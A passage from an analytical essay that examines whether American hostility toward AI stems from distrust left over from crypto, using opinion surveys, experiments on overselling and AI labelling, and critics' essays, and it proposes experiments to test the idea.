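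The broken-promise route predicts the opposite, that hostility should be strongest among users. The comparison is weaker evidence against that route than it looks, because people who distrusted crypto had good reason not to buy it. But the trend over time also counts against it. Disappointment among investors fell by seven points between 2023 and 2024 as prices recovered, while public confidence stayed about the same. Most investors hadn't lost much anyway. In 2023, 60% said crypto had made no difference to their finances, and the rest divided almost evenly between those it had helped and those it had hurt.

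NFTs are a more extreme case. In July 2022, about half of Americans had heard of them but only 2% had bought one, so nearly everyone who despised NFTs had never bought one. These critics may still have been reacting to broken promises, having watched other people lose money and concluded that the sellers had lied. That would be distrust of the promoters rather than disappointment with a product.

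Many more people use AI than crypto. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that about a quarter used them every day. The true increase may be somewhat larger than 16 points, because the question changed. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one, which should exclude people who had tried a chatbot and given up. ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while crypto use rose two or three points.

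Use of AI and concern about it are both high, and both have been rising among young people. Unlike critics of crypto, who had usually avoided it, critics of AI are quite likely to have used a chatbot in the past week.

### Surveys that asked about both

Comparing separate polls on AI and crypto is risky because the questions differ, so it is better to ask the same people about both. YouGov did this with 1,000 American citizens in *Emerging Technology* (2022) and repeated the exercise in *Emerging Technology* (2023) and *Emerging Technology* (2024), each time in April. It asked people about each technology they had heard of. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage who thought the technology would be good for society if it became widespread, and the second is the percentage who thought it would be bad. The last column gives the percentages in 2022, 2023 and 2024 who thought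 the technology was likely to become widespread.

| Technology | 2022: good / bad | 2023: good / bad | 2024: good / bad | Likely to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43 / 30 | 37 / 33 | 33 / 37 | 69, 77, 82 |
| Cryptocurrency | 28 / 37 | 31 / 43 | 23 / 45 | 50, 50, 51 |
| NFTs | 23 / 40 | 32 / 36 | 15 / 51 | 39, 41, 28 |
| Blockchain | 39 / 21 | 47 / 22 | 34 / 26 | 48, 58, 49 |

Between 2022 and 2024, Americans became more certain that AI would spread and less certain that they would like the result. Opinion of NFTs also worsened, but by 2024 most people who had heard of them no longer expected them to catch on. YouGov reported that the share of Americans who thought computers were already more intelligent than people doubled from 15% to 30% over the same period, though it had changed the question slightly after 2022.

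The change in opinion between April 2022 and April 2023, when TerraUSD and FTX both collapsed, is the best test in these surveys of whether crypto's troubles damaged other technologies. The share of respondents who said "good" rose for twelve of the sixteen technologies YouGov asked about, even crypto and NFTs. It stayed level for two and slipped by one point for artificial organs. AI had the only clear fall, of six points. Blockchain, which has far more in common with crypto than AI does, rose by eight points.

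A single sample of 1,000 people can easily overstate approval of new technology by a few points, and the 2023 sample may have done so, since most of the ratings dropped again in 2024. The blockchain figures are even less precise because only about half of the respondents had heard of it. But if the 2023 sample was too favorable overall, AI's fall is more striking. Distrust left over from crypto seems unlikely to explain that fall, because it should have lowered blockchain's rating too.

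Echelon Insights' *The New Politics of American Business* (2026) lends more support to the idea that distrust of crypto has carried over to AI. In January 2026, the polling firm asked 1,029 likely voters what they thought of companies in thirteen industries. Crypto companies came last, with 22% favourable and 48% unfavourable. AI companies came third from last, just above online betting companies, with 35% favourable and 44% unfavourable. The firm also sorted the voters into seven groups based on their answers. The five groups that disliked crypto companies on balance also disliked AI companies.

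This overlap is consistent with distrust of crypto spreading to AI, but a general dislike of risky new businesses would also produce it. Four of the five groups also disliked betting companies, and AI can hardly have inherited its reputation from sports betting. One of those four groups, mostly Democrats who like technology, also distinguished between crypto and AI, disliking crypto companies by a margin of 72 points and AI companies by only 6.

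AI has overtaken crypto as an environmental worry. In September 2025, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 3,154 adults for *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). Of these, 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29% for crypto, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. A few years earlier, bitcoin mining had been the standard example of computers wasting electricity.

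The size of the damage alone can't explain these answers. Livestock farming produces more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, while all data centres use less than 2% of its electricity. Part of the reason may be that AI's power use is growing quickly, while meat's emissions are already familiar. Some people who already dislike AI may also mention the environment because it is a respectable objection.

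### Whether AI has disappointed people

None of these surveys measured disappointment properly, which would require asking people what they expected of AI and later asking the same people how it had turned out. Talker Research (2026) came closest when it asked 2,000 internet users in March 2026 whether AI had lived up to the capabilities they had heard about. Of those surveyed, 30% said it had completely, 48% said it had partially, 17% said it hadn't yet but might, and 6% said it never would.

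The result is hard to interpret because "partially" could describe either a satisfied customer or an annoyed one. The company also ran the survey for its own publicity, and did so online, which left out people who avoid the internet. Still, only about a quarter thought AI had failed to live up to its description so far, while 40% had a positive view of it and 30% a negative one. In Pew's 2022 survey, almost half of crypto users said their investments had done worse than they expected.

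Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a better survey with a less direct question. The university telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults in March 2026 and asked whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. 51% said faster, 38% about as fast, and only 8% not as fast. If hostility came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver, far more people should have said that progress was slow. (Someone could, however, be amazed at the speed of development and still find the chatbot on her bank's website useless.)

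Users also report that chatbots help them. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users found them helpful for productivity and one in ten found them harmful. Users were more divided on creativity, with 21% of adults saying chatbots helped theirs and 11% saying they hurt it. According to McClain and Park, users under 30 were as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say they helped it.

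The best evidence that people are dissatisfied with AI as a product concerns its accuracy. In Quinnipiac's survey, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, which is a serious complaint about a product sold as a source of answers. But that figure had hardly changed since April 2025, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over the same eleven months. Doubts about accuracy can explain why many people never liked AI, but they don't explain why opinion got worse, because they stayed about the same.

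In an Economist poll in February 2026, 54% said that companies were investing too much in AI (YouGov, 2026). This result may also reflect disbelief in the hype, since some of these people may have expected the money to be wasted. Others may have feared that the investment would succeed, and the question did not distinguish between the two groups.

### What people say worries them

Most people say AI threatens jobs when pollsters raise the subject. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the figure was 79%. In Quinnipiac's survey, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year and was highest among the youngest adults, at 81%.

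Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed people in Quinnipiac's survey were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% the year before. People also view AI's effects on society more negatively than its effects on themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally and 23% expected it to be good. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about effects so far, 30% of people said AI had been good for their own lives and 26% said it had been bad, but the balance for society was clearly negative.

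So people's fear for themselves can't fully explain the fourth route, in which they believe the promise and fear it. Some of those who expect mass unemployment are presumably worried about their children or their town. Others may be repeating what they have read, since it is easy to agree with a gloomy forecast when doing so has no consequences. Workers may also be too confident about their own jobs, because people tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others.

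In Gallup's survey, Americans still thought that AI did worse than people at every task asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving, medical advice and financial advice, though fewer thought so than in 2023. Yet nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Many must therefore expect employers to replace people with something worse, or with something that isn't good enough yet. That fits workers who never believed in AI's promise but expect their employers to act on it, a view that doesn't fall neatly under either disappointment or belief in the promise.

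Concern about jobs is less dominant when people answer in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When Pew asked them for the main reason, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. New Space Economy reports that 27% gave this answer, 18% mentioned the accuracy of information and 17% mentioned loss of control. About half of all adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships.

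Most of these worries assume that AI will work. For example, people would not lose their writing skills to a chatbot that was too poor to use. Misinformation only partly fits this pattern, because a system can mislead people by making mistakes or by producing convincing fakes. Complaints about cost and fairness concern the terms on which companies introduce AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists electricity bills, damage to the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy alongside jobs, and people can object to all of these however well AI works.

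Of all the complaints about AI, people disagree least about its speed. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A few months later, YouGov (2026) found 65% and 1%, with majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents saying too quickly. Disappointment with AI products probably doesn't explain these answers, since disappointed customers normally want the next version sooner.

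In Quinnipiac's results, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited. These results don't support the idea that the concern comes from ignorance. Knowing about AI seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds, although people's reports of their own knowledge aren't very reliable.

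### Distrust of companies, and a change of sides

Most Americans don't trust the companies that make or use AI. In a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses even somewhat to use it responsibly. Distrust at this level could sustain a lot of hostility, but it is a weaker explanation for the changes in opinion. Pew's figure was the same in 2024, and the trust Gallup measured was lower than in 2025 but higher than in 2023.

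Young adults are again an exception. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who had at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Their opinion of AI's effects also got worse that year. Distrust of companies may have made them think worse of AI, or fear of AI may have made them think worse of the companies selling it. The two surveys can't show which came first because they questioned different people.

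The public doesn't seem to object to technology companies in general. In Echelon's survey, 70% viewed them favourably and 10% unfavourably, making them the most popular of the thirteen industries and far more popular than AI companies. Respondents may have been thinking of the company that made their phone. But some of those companies also make AI, so dislike of the whole technology industry can't be the main reason AI is unpopular.

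The partisan reversal in confidence in AI is better evidence that the identity of the promoters matters. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in AI companies rose from 59% to 65% over roughly the same period, while the share of Republicans fell from 60% to 53%.

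Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and he and several heads of technology companies had become conspicuous allies, but AI itself hadn't changed in any way that would obviously please Republicans and annoy Democrats. The politics of crypto changed in a similar way. Trump courted the industry in the 2024 campaign, and Pew Research Center (2026) found the first partisan gap in crypto use, with 22% of Republicans having used it, up from 16% in 2021.

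Party loyalty has changed who distrusts AI more than how many people do. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI stayed at about 46%. Majorities in both parties still want strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans), so AI hasn't yet become an ordinary partisan issue, even though the parties have switched places on trusting it.

### Concern and opposition

People can be concerned about AI without wanting to stop it. Pew's main question measures whether concern or excitement is stronger, so it groups a mildly uneasy person who finds AI dull with someone who wants it banned. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of adults were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both. Slightly fewer than half of the concerned adults were "very" concerned.

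Questions about particular uses come closer to measuring opposition, and the answers vary a lot:

- 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedules.
- 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, and 36% supported it.
- 38% wanted the government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, while 45% would settle for disclosure.
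- If AI were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 14% would still want to rely on a human alone. 81% would want both.

The public firmly rejects AI as a boss but would welcome it in medical scanning as long as a doctor is there too. People mostly object to how AI is introduced. Not all of the 80% who are concerned about AI are against it, although a smaller group clearly does want to keep it out altogether.

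Question wording can change the result as much as several years of events. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings about a list of people and things on a five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle. Gizmodo reported that 26% were positive about AI, 27% neutral and 46% negative. In July 2026 the polling firm HarrisX found 56% of voters favourable towards AI and 36% unfavourable (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Only 8% gave neither answer, so HarrisX probably pushed undecided people to choose.

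That can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of NBC's neutral voters had chosen "favourable", the total would have been 53%, and 46% would still have been negative. The two polls may have reached different kinds of people, since online panels tend to attract people who are comfortable with technology. Earlier questions can also affect later answers. HarrisX asked whether AI could spare people repetitive tasks, and people who had just agreed might have viewed AI more favourably. Neither poll reliably shows exactly how many Americans dislike AI. The trend in answers to an unchanged question is much more reliable.

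The trends are based on different people each time, or at least the published averages are. They can show that young adults became more worried, but not whether a particular graduate lost confidence after using a chatbot, failing to find work or watching a speech. The samples also leave out some people. Pew warns that its Asian American respondents are mainly English speakers, and several of the other polls covered only registered voters.

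### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. The median across all 25 countries was 34%. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, and most people there said they were equally concerned and excited.

South Korea is a good place to look for distrust carried over from crypto. By early 2025 about 16 million people, roughly three in ten of the population, had accounts at the country's main crypto exchanges. Do Kwon, who created TerraUSD and Luna, is South Korean, and by one estimate about 280,000 South Koreans held Luna when it collapsed. If a bad experience with crypto were enough to turn people against AI, South Koreans would be among the most hostile to it in the world. They differ from Americans in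 many other ways, including a government that has promoted AI heavily and an economy that earns a great deal from making memory chips for it. Those advantages may have outweighed any resentment about Luna, but they also suggest that expected gains from AI influence people's opinion of it more than past losses on crypto do.

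## What experiments show about overpromising and the label "AI"

Experiments can test whether big claims about AI cause people to dislike it, whereas surveys can show only that people have heard the claims and dislike AI. In some experiments, researchers give everyone the same product, randomly choose who hears inflated claims about it, and compare the reactions. In others, they leave out the claims and vary only whether people think AI was involved.

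Overselling disappoints people, but the effects are mild, and people sometimes still prefer an oversold product to an undersold one. Mentioning AI lowers trust more consistently, often for reasons that have little to do with hype.

### Two theories of disappointment

Expectation disconfirmation is the finding that people judge a product by how far it falls short of or exceeds their expectations. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) uses a version in which people become less satisfied with a system, and less willing to keep using it, when it does less than they expected. For example, if a chatbot deserves six out of ten, someone who expected a nine will rate it below six, and someone who expected a three will rate it above six.

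This is called contrast theory. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested it against assimilation theory, which predicts that people see what they expect to see. The person who expected a nine would then mark the chatbot above six. Both things can happen at once, so a rough equation helps:

R = P + (a − c)(E − P)

R is the rating, P is how well the product performs, E is what the user expected, a is the strength of assimilation and c is the strength of contrast. If a is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the person who expected a nine gives the chatbot 6.6, and overselling has worked. If those values are swapped, she gives it 5.4, and overselling has backfired. The experiments give some idea of whether a or c is larger, though they don't measure the two separately.

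### Raising and lowering expectations

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett built an AI Scheduling Assistant designed to fall short of people's expectations. It scanned emails and highlighted sentences it classified as requests to meet. It was right about only half of the emails, whereas people in a pre-test had expected about 75%. Before using it, some participants saw a gauge showing its accuracy, some examples of its decisions, or a slider that made it more or less cautious about highlighting. They spent about 15 seconds on average looking at this.

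The main experiment analysed data from 325 people and used two equally accurate versions of the assistant that made different errors. One missed 8 of 13 real requests. People who used it unprepared rated their acceptance of it at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.23 for those who had seen one of the three aids. That difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), though it rests on only 81 people. The other version wrongly highlighted 8 of 13 ordinary emails, but people could easily ignore the highlights. This version disappointed them much less, and preparing them made no significant difference. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that expectation disconfirmation predicts this result, since a warning can only soften a disappointment that would otherwise have happened.

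Khadpe and colleagues told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Customer-support workers secretly typed the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read. In the first experiment, with 140 people, those who had read the humbler descriptions were more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 out of 5, against 3.42). The description accounted for about 12% of the variation in willingness (η² = 0.12). A second experiment, with about 20 people for each of five descriptions, found a clear benefit only for the toddler description.

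This supports contrast theory, but it isn't a good test of hype, because the experiment mostly compared a large pleasant surprise with a small one. A competent human was doing the bot's work, so even the people who expected a professional found the bot more usable than they had predicted.

Khadpe and colleagues also showed why companies might oversell anyway. They asked 80 other people, who had only read a description of the bot, whether they would try it. The impressive descriptions scored 2.95 out of 5 and the humble ones 1.5. A company that compares its product to a toddler may therefore attract few users, even if those users end up very satisfied.

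A newer experiment with real chatbots found that overselling can still work after people have used the product. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 Americans one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A third read an accurate description of their model, a third read that they had a better model than they did, and a third read that they had a worse one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write to a possible employer and invent funny acronyms.

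Before starting, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. On usefulness and ease of use, d was 0.43. After three tasks, the oversold group had lowered their ratings and the undersold group had raised theirs, but the gap hadn't fully closed. The oversold group gave higher ratings even though they had used weaker models on average, since nobody can oversell the best model. The quality of the finished work depended on the model and not on its description.

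In terms of the equation, contrast was stronger than assimilation for Khadpe and colleagues' participants, and weaker for Morabito and colleagues'. The experiments measured different things, since someone can think a chatbot is clever without wanting to use it again. The difference between a toddler and a travel agent is also much cruder than the difference between two versions of GPT. Across the experiments, however, overselling left people less pleasantly surprised than underselling did, and sometimes disappointed.

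False claims that a product contains AI have had little effect once people use it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse and falsely told them in some rounds that AI was improving their aim. The claim raised expectations sharply (η² = 0.463), but afterwards the students rated the "AI" mouse no better or worse than the plain one, and they clicked equally well with both. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which also used a sham AI, however, found that high expectations improved people's opinion of their own performance, another example of assimilation.

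When a chatbot fails, its users mostly seem to leave, so these findings don't look much like a backlash. Texas A&M University (2026) described research on booking chatbots in which discomfort at a chatbot's flaws cut people's willingness to continue by nearly 38%. Inaccuracy caused by far the most discomfort. Such customers can go to another platform.

### Boasting about AI and hiding it

People also have expectations about how a company will behave. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) combined a field study of 35 people with an experiment on 132. When a transparency tool showed owners that a device was using data in ways they hadn't expected, they became less satisfied and less inclined to keep it, a problem that improving the device's performance wouldn't fix.

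In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) compared falsely claiming to use AI with falsely denying it. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance that turned out to cover less than they had hoped. The insurer said either that it used AI or that it didn't, and participants later learned whether this was true. Participants judged an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI about the same as one that truthfully said it did. They judged an insurer that secretly used AI much more harshly than one that truthfully said it didn't (d = 0.97).

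The researchers, who had expected people to be used to boasts about AI, attribute this to a feeling of betrayal. The result could also reflect a dislike of AI itself, because the insurer that falsely boasts of using AI doesn't use it, while the one that conceals its use does. Suppose people subtract L from their rating for a lie and A for using AI in health insurance. The false boaster is then rated L − A lower than its honest counterpart, and the secretive insurer L + A lower. If L and A are both about half a standard deviation, the gaps are roughly zero and one standard deviation, as they were here. People might then resent a false boast just as much as a false denial, but be relieved that no AI was involved.

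On either explanation, hidden AI bothered people far more than imaginary AI did. People object to the terms on which companies introduce AI, and more modest advertising wouldn't fix that.

### What the label does to trust

Labelling a product "AI" often puts customers off, although companies expect the label to attract them. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less likely to want the television. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that the result was the same across eight categories of products and services, and stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and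 financial services. Cicek attributes the effect to lower "emotional trust".

Hype may be part of the reason. CMOtech Asia's *AI-focused marketing risks eroding trust, says new research* (2025) describes a study of more than 8,600 social media posts and three experiments with 700 consumers. When companies emphasised the AI in their services, people thought the companies were exaggerating and were less inclined to use it. However, a customer could also dislike an AI television for reasons other than hype, for example because she reasonably expects it to collect more data about her or keep offering help she hasn't asked for.

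People also lose trust in others who admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this in all thirteen of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Adding that a human had checked the work or that AI had only proofread it didn't help. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. People who use AI therefore have an incentive to keep quiet about it, which could make everyone more suspicious over time.

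### The word, the quality and the effort

These penalties could come from the word "AI", from the quality of what AI produces, or from a feeling that the user didn't make an effort. Researchers can isolate the effect of quality by comparing human and AI work with the labels hidden. To isolate the effect of the label, they can show everyone the same work and change only whether they say a person or AI made it.

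*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers who didn't know who had written news articles found the computer-written versions more credible. When the articles carried labels, readers preferred the ones labelled as human. It also describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. Poor quality can't explain either result. *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* found that consumers preferred GPT-4's posts to human ones, so people don't always dislike what AI writes.

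The penalty for the label is usually small. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, first found no meaningful effect for short stories, only for emotional poems written in the first person. *The authenticity penalty* reports a larger series of sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, that did find a general penalty for creative writing. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average (d = 0.24) when people thought AI was involved, and the drop was significant in fourteen of the experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen reader who thinks a story is by AI will rate it lower than one who thinks it is by a human about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no penalty. A single experiment can easily miss an effect this small.

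Readers seem to mind AI authorship most when they expect the writing to express a person's feelings. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people judged a fictitious author before and after learning that AI had done the writing. Afterward, they thought the author was less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially when the writing was emotional or personal. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some appreciated its use, but Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity with AI didn't remove the loss of trust.

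Doubts about effort and skill explain a good part of the harsher judgment that people face for using AI. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers rated essays and stories lower especially when AI had generated the content. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that heavy use of AI made people less willing to pledge money to a crowdfunding project, and that about 84% of this effect came from a lower opinion of the creator's competence. A clear explanation of the AI use made people more willing to pledge. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI is typical, committed and authentic.

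Such breakdowns show that people's answers are correlated, but they don't prove that doubts about effort caused the distrust. A better test would tell some clients that a designer spent forty hours on a logo with AI and others that she spent one hour on it without AI. If the first group still trusted her less, doubts about her effort couldn't be the explanation.

People who distrust a professor for grading with AI aren't necessarily hostile to AI. A student might use a chatbot every day and still feel that she is paying for the professor's own judgement. The experiments on products such as televisions need another explanation, because a product can't be blamed for avoiding work.

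The label "AI" can also help. Von Felten and colleagues review experiments in which people thought the same system was more competent when it was called "AI" rather than "computer", though in some uses they also thought it was less fair or trustworthy. Just mentioning AI made players enjoy a game more. In another experiment, calling a statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not whether they followed its advice.

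For crypto, the closest parallel in the evidence so far is the jump in companies' share prices when they started talking about blockchain. Those investors could profit from a fashionable word if others fell for it, but customers benefit only if the product is better. The label "AI" can likewise impress investors while putting off customers, and Cicek advises marketers to describe a product's features instead of using the label.

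### From one session to several years

Random assignment makes these experiments better than surveys at showing that a claim or a label caused a reaction. Their weakness is that the reactions are brief. In Kocielnik and colleagues' main experiment, participants finished in about ten minutes. They were paid, they could leave, and nobody lost a job or savings.

Small disappointments might add up over the years or fade. Suppose each one lowers a person's trust by s, and a fraction r of the accumulated damage remains when the next one arrives. After many disappointments, the total loss approaches s/(1 − r). If each disappointment lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations and half the damage remains, the loss levels off at 0.4. If nine tenths remains, it levels off at 2, enough to turn a fairly trusting person into a very suspicious one. Researchers can measure s in a single session, but they would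 have to follow the same people for months to estimate r.

The experiments also tested claims about what a product can do today, not the industry's promises about the future. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people liked a model more when they were told it was more capable, but they were rating it as a tool for themselves. They might have reacted very differently if told that their employer had bought it. A new experiment could describe the same capable system to everyone, but tell half that they would control it and half that their employer would. If the second group were more hostile, that would support the idea that people oppose AI because they believe it will work.

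### A test for carried-over distrust

There is some evidence that distrust can spread between AI products. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people treated separate AI systems as a single intelligence, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. When a model showed weaknesses early on, people later underestimated it. A bad experience with one chatbot might therefore damage the reputation of others. Crypto and AI have much less in common than two chatbots do, so distrust of one would have to spread to the other through the people selling them or the way they sell them.

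An inexpensive experiment could ask people to read one of three articles before judging a new AI product. One article would cover the collapse of FTX, another a fraud of similar size unrelated to technology, and the third something harmless. If the FTX article lowered trust in the product more than the other fraud article did, that would suggest that distrust carries over from crypto specifically. If both lowered it equally, that would suggest that reading about any fraud makes people more suspicious. But the experiment would only show how people judge an AI product right after being reminded of FTX, and most people hear about new chatbots without such a reminder.

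It would be better to create the first disappointment in the experiment. Researchers could invent a financial app, give participants a small sum to invest through it, and assign them at random to four groups:

| Group | Claims about the app | How well the app works |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inflated | Badly |
| B | Modest | Badly |
| C | Inflated | Well |
| D | Modest | Well |

A month later, everyone would try the same AI assistant after being given the same description of it. If any bad product makes people wary, groups A and B should both trust the assistant less than C and D do. If people just dislike boasting, trust should be lower in A and C than in B and D. If broken promises do extra damage, trust should be especially low in A. That extra damage would be (B − A) − (D − C), where each letter stands for the group's average trust in the assistant.

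Half of each group should hear that the app's makers also built the assistant, and half that an unrelated company did. If participants distrusted the assistant only when it came from the app's makers, that would be ordinary caution about people who had already let them down. Distrust that extended to the unrelated company would be much closer to what people mean when they say that crypto gave AI a bad name. Participants should also rate a product without hype, such as a new kettle, to check whether they have become suspicious of everything.

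The experiment would need about 3,200 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For a d of 0.2, that is 400 per group. The extra damage from broken promises is a difference between two differences, which doubles the number to 800 in each of four groups. Testing whether the damage depends on who made the assistant would take several times more people.

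Ratings alone wouldn't show whether people had come to oppose the technology. The researchers could also offer everyone a choice between the AI assistant and a slower human service, and measure how much of their payment people would give up to avoid the AI. They could then invite people to sign a real petition to restrict such assistants. Someone who was only disappointed would probably choose the human but not sign the petition.

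## How critics and online communities linked AI to crypto

Some of the best-known critics of AI were critics of crypto first. They had spent years arguing that crypto was heavily promoted but mostly useless, and when its promoters began to talk about AI, many of these critics recognised the sales pitch. Their essays give reasons for extending their distrust of crypto to AI, and readers can check those reasons.

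### The argument that AI repeats crypto

In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, the programmer and crypto critic Stephen Diehl blames the backlash on the technology industry's record over the past ten years. He thinks the industry had used up the public's goodwill by the time AI companies promised to cure all diseases. Social media companies had promised to connect people but spread misinformation, and crypto's promoters had promised financial freedom but produced a speculative bubble full of scams. The metaverse, a much-advertised set of virtual worlds, stayed nearly empty, and the "gig economy" often meant insecure work. Diehl also cites Theranos, whose blood tests didn't work, and WeWork, an office-rental company that investors had wildly overvalued.

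Crypto is only one of six items on that list, so on this account AI would have met plenty of suspicion even without crypto. Diehl also gives reasons that have little to do with the past, including some AI leaders' unusual political and philosophical views and their companies' use of copyrighted work without permission.

This history gives people a quick way to dismiss claims about AI. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, calling such claims a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy" is highly effective, perhaps especially after a scandal like Theranos.

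In their 2024 essay *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks focus on how companies make a technology look inevitable. They recall the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. IBM rearranged its customers' offices around its computers, and the more an office changed, the harder it was to go back. A company that gets even a poor product built into enough systems early may therefore keep it there. They place blockchain and the metaverse in the same pattern, and argue that the harm outlasts the boom. They report that plans to retire American coal plants had slowed by 40%, with politicians and lobbyists citing the need to win an "AI war", and that Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 30% higher than in 2020.

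Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, argue that hype cycles have become a way to generate capital. Investors who can sell near the peak don't need the technology to reach a plateau of productivity. Uber and WeWork are their main examples. Blockchain appears only in a list of fashionable topics that academics have rushed to write about. The paper is partly a warning to colleagues, since researchers also win grants and jobs by joining a boom.

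None of these authors concludes that AI must be worthless because crypto was. Diehl calls the claim that AI has "no uses" an overcorrection, and Sramek and Yatani expect substantial benefits from AI. Widder and Hicks are more dismissive and think language models often make employees less productive, but they worry mainly about what the boom will leave behind.

Tax Research UK's *Crypto or AI which bubble bursts first* (2025) says that crypto and AI are both "built on fantasy". The crypto critic Gerard called AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters."

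### From hype to emptiness

The blunt version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the same people promote both technologies.
2. They use the same rhetoric, above all the claim that the technology is inevitable.
3. Both technologies impose costs on people who didn't choose them.
4. So AI is as empty as crypto.

All three premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The dot-com boom also had serial promoters and talk of inevitability, yet the internet proved useful.

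Promoters' claims that a technology is inevitable are probably weak evidence that it is worthless. Salespeople have a reason to exaggerate whatever they are selling, so they probably make such claims about useful technologies nearly as often as about worthless ones. To use invented figures, if half of all new technologies are worthless, and promoters call 90% of the worthless ones and 80% of the useful ones inevitable, then the share of worthless technologies among those called inevitable is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, only slightly above the share among all new technologies.

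A promoter's record is more informative in some cases than in others. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so an investor who backed both crypto and AI could easily have been wrong about one and right about the other. Someone who sold a fake coin in 2021 is quite likely to be selling a fake AI product now, but that is evidence about the seller's company, not about ChatGPT.

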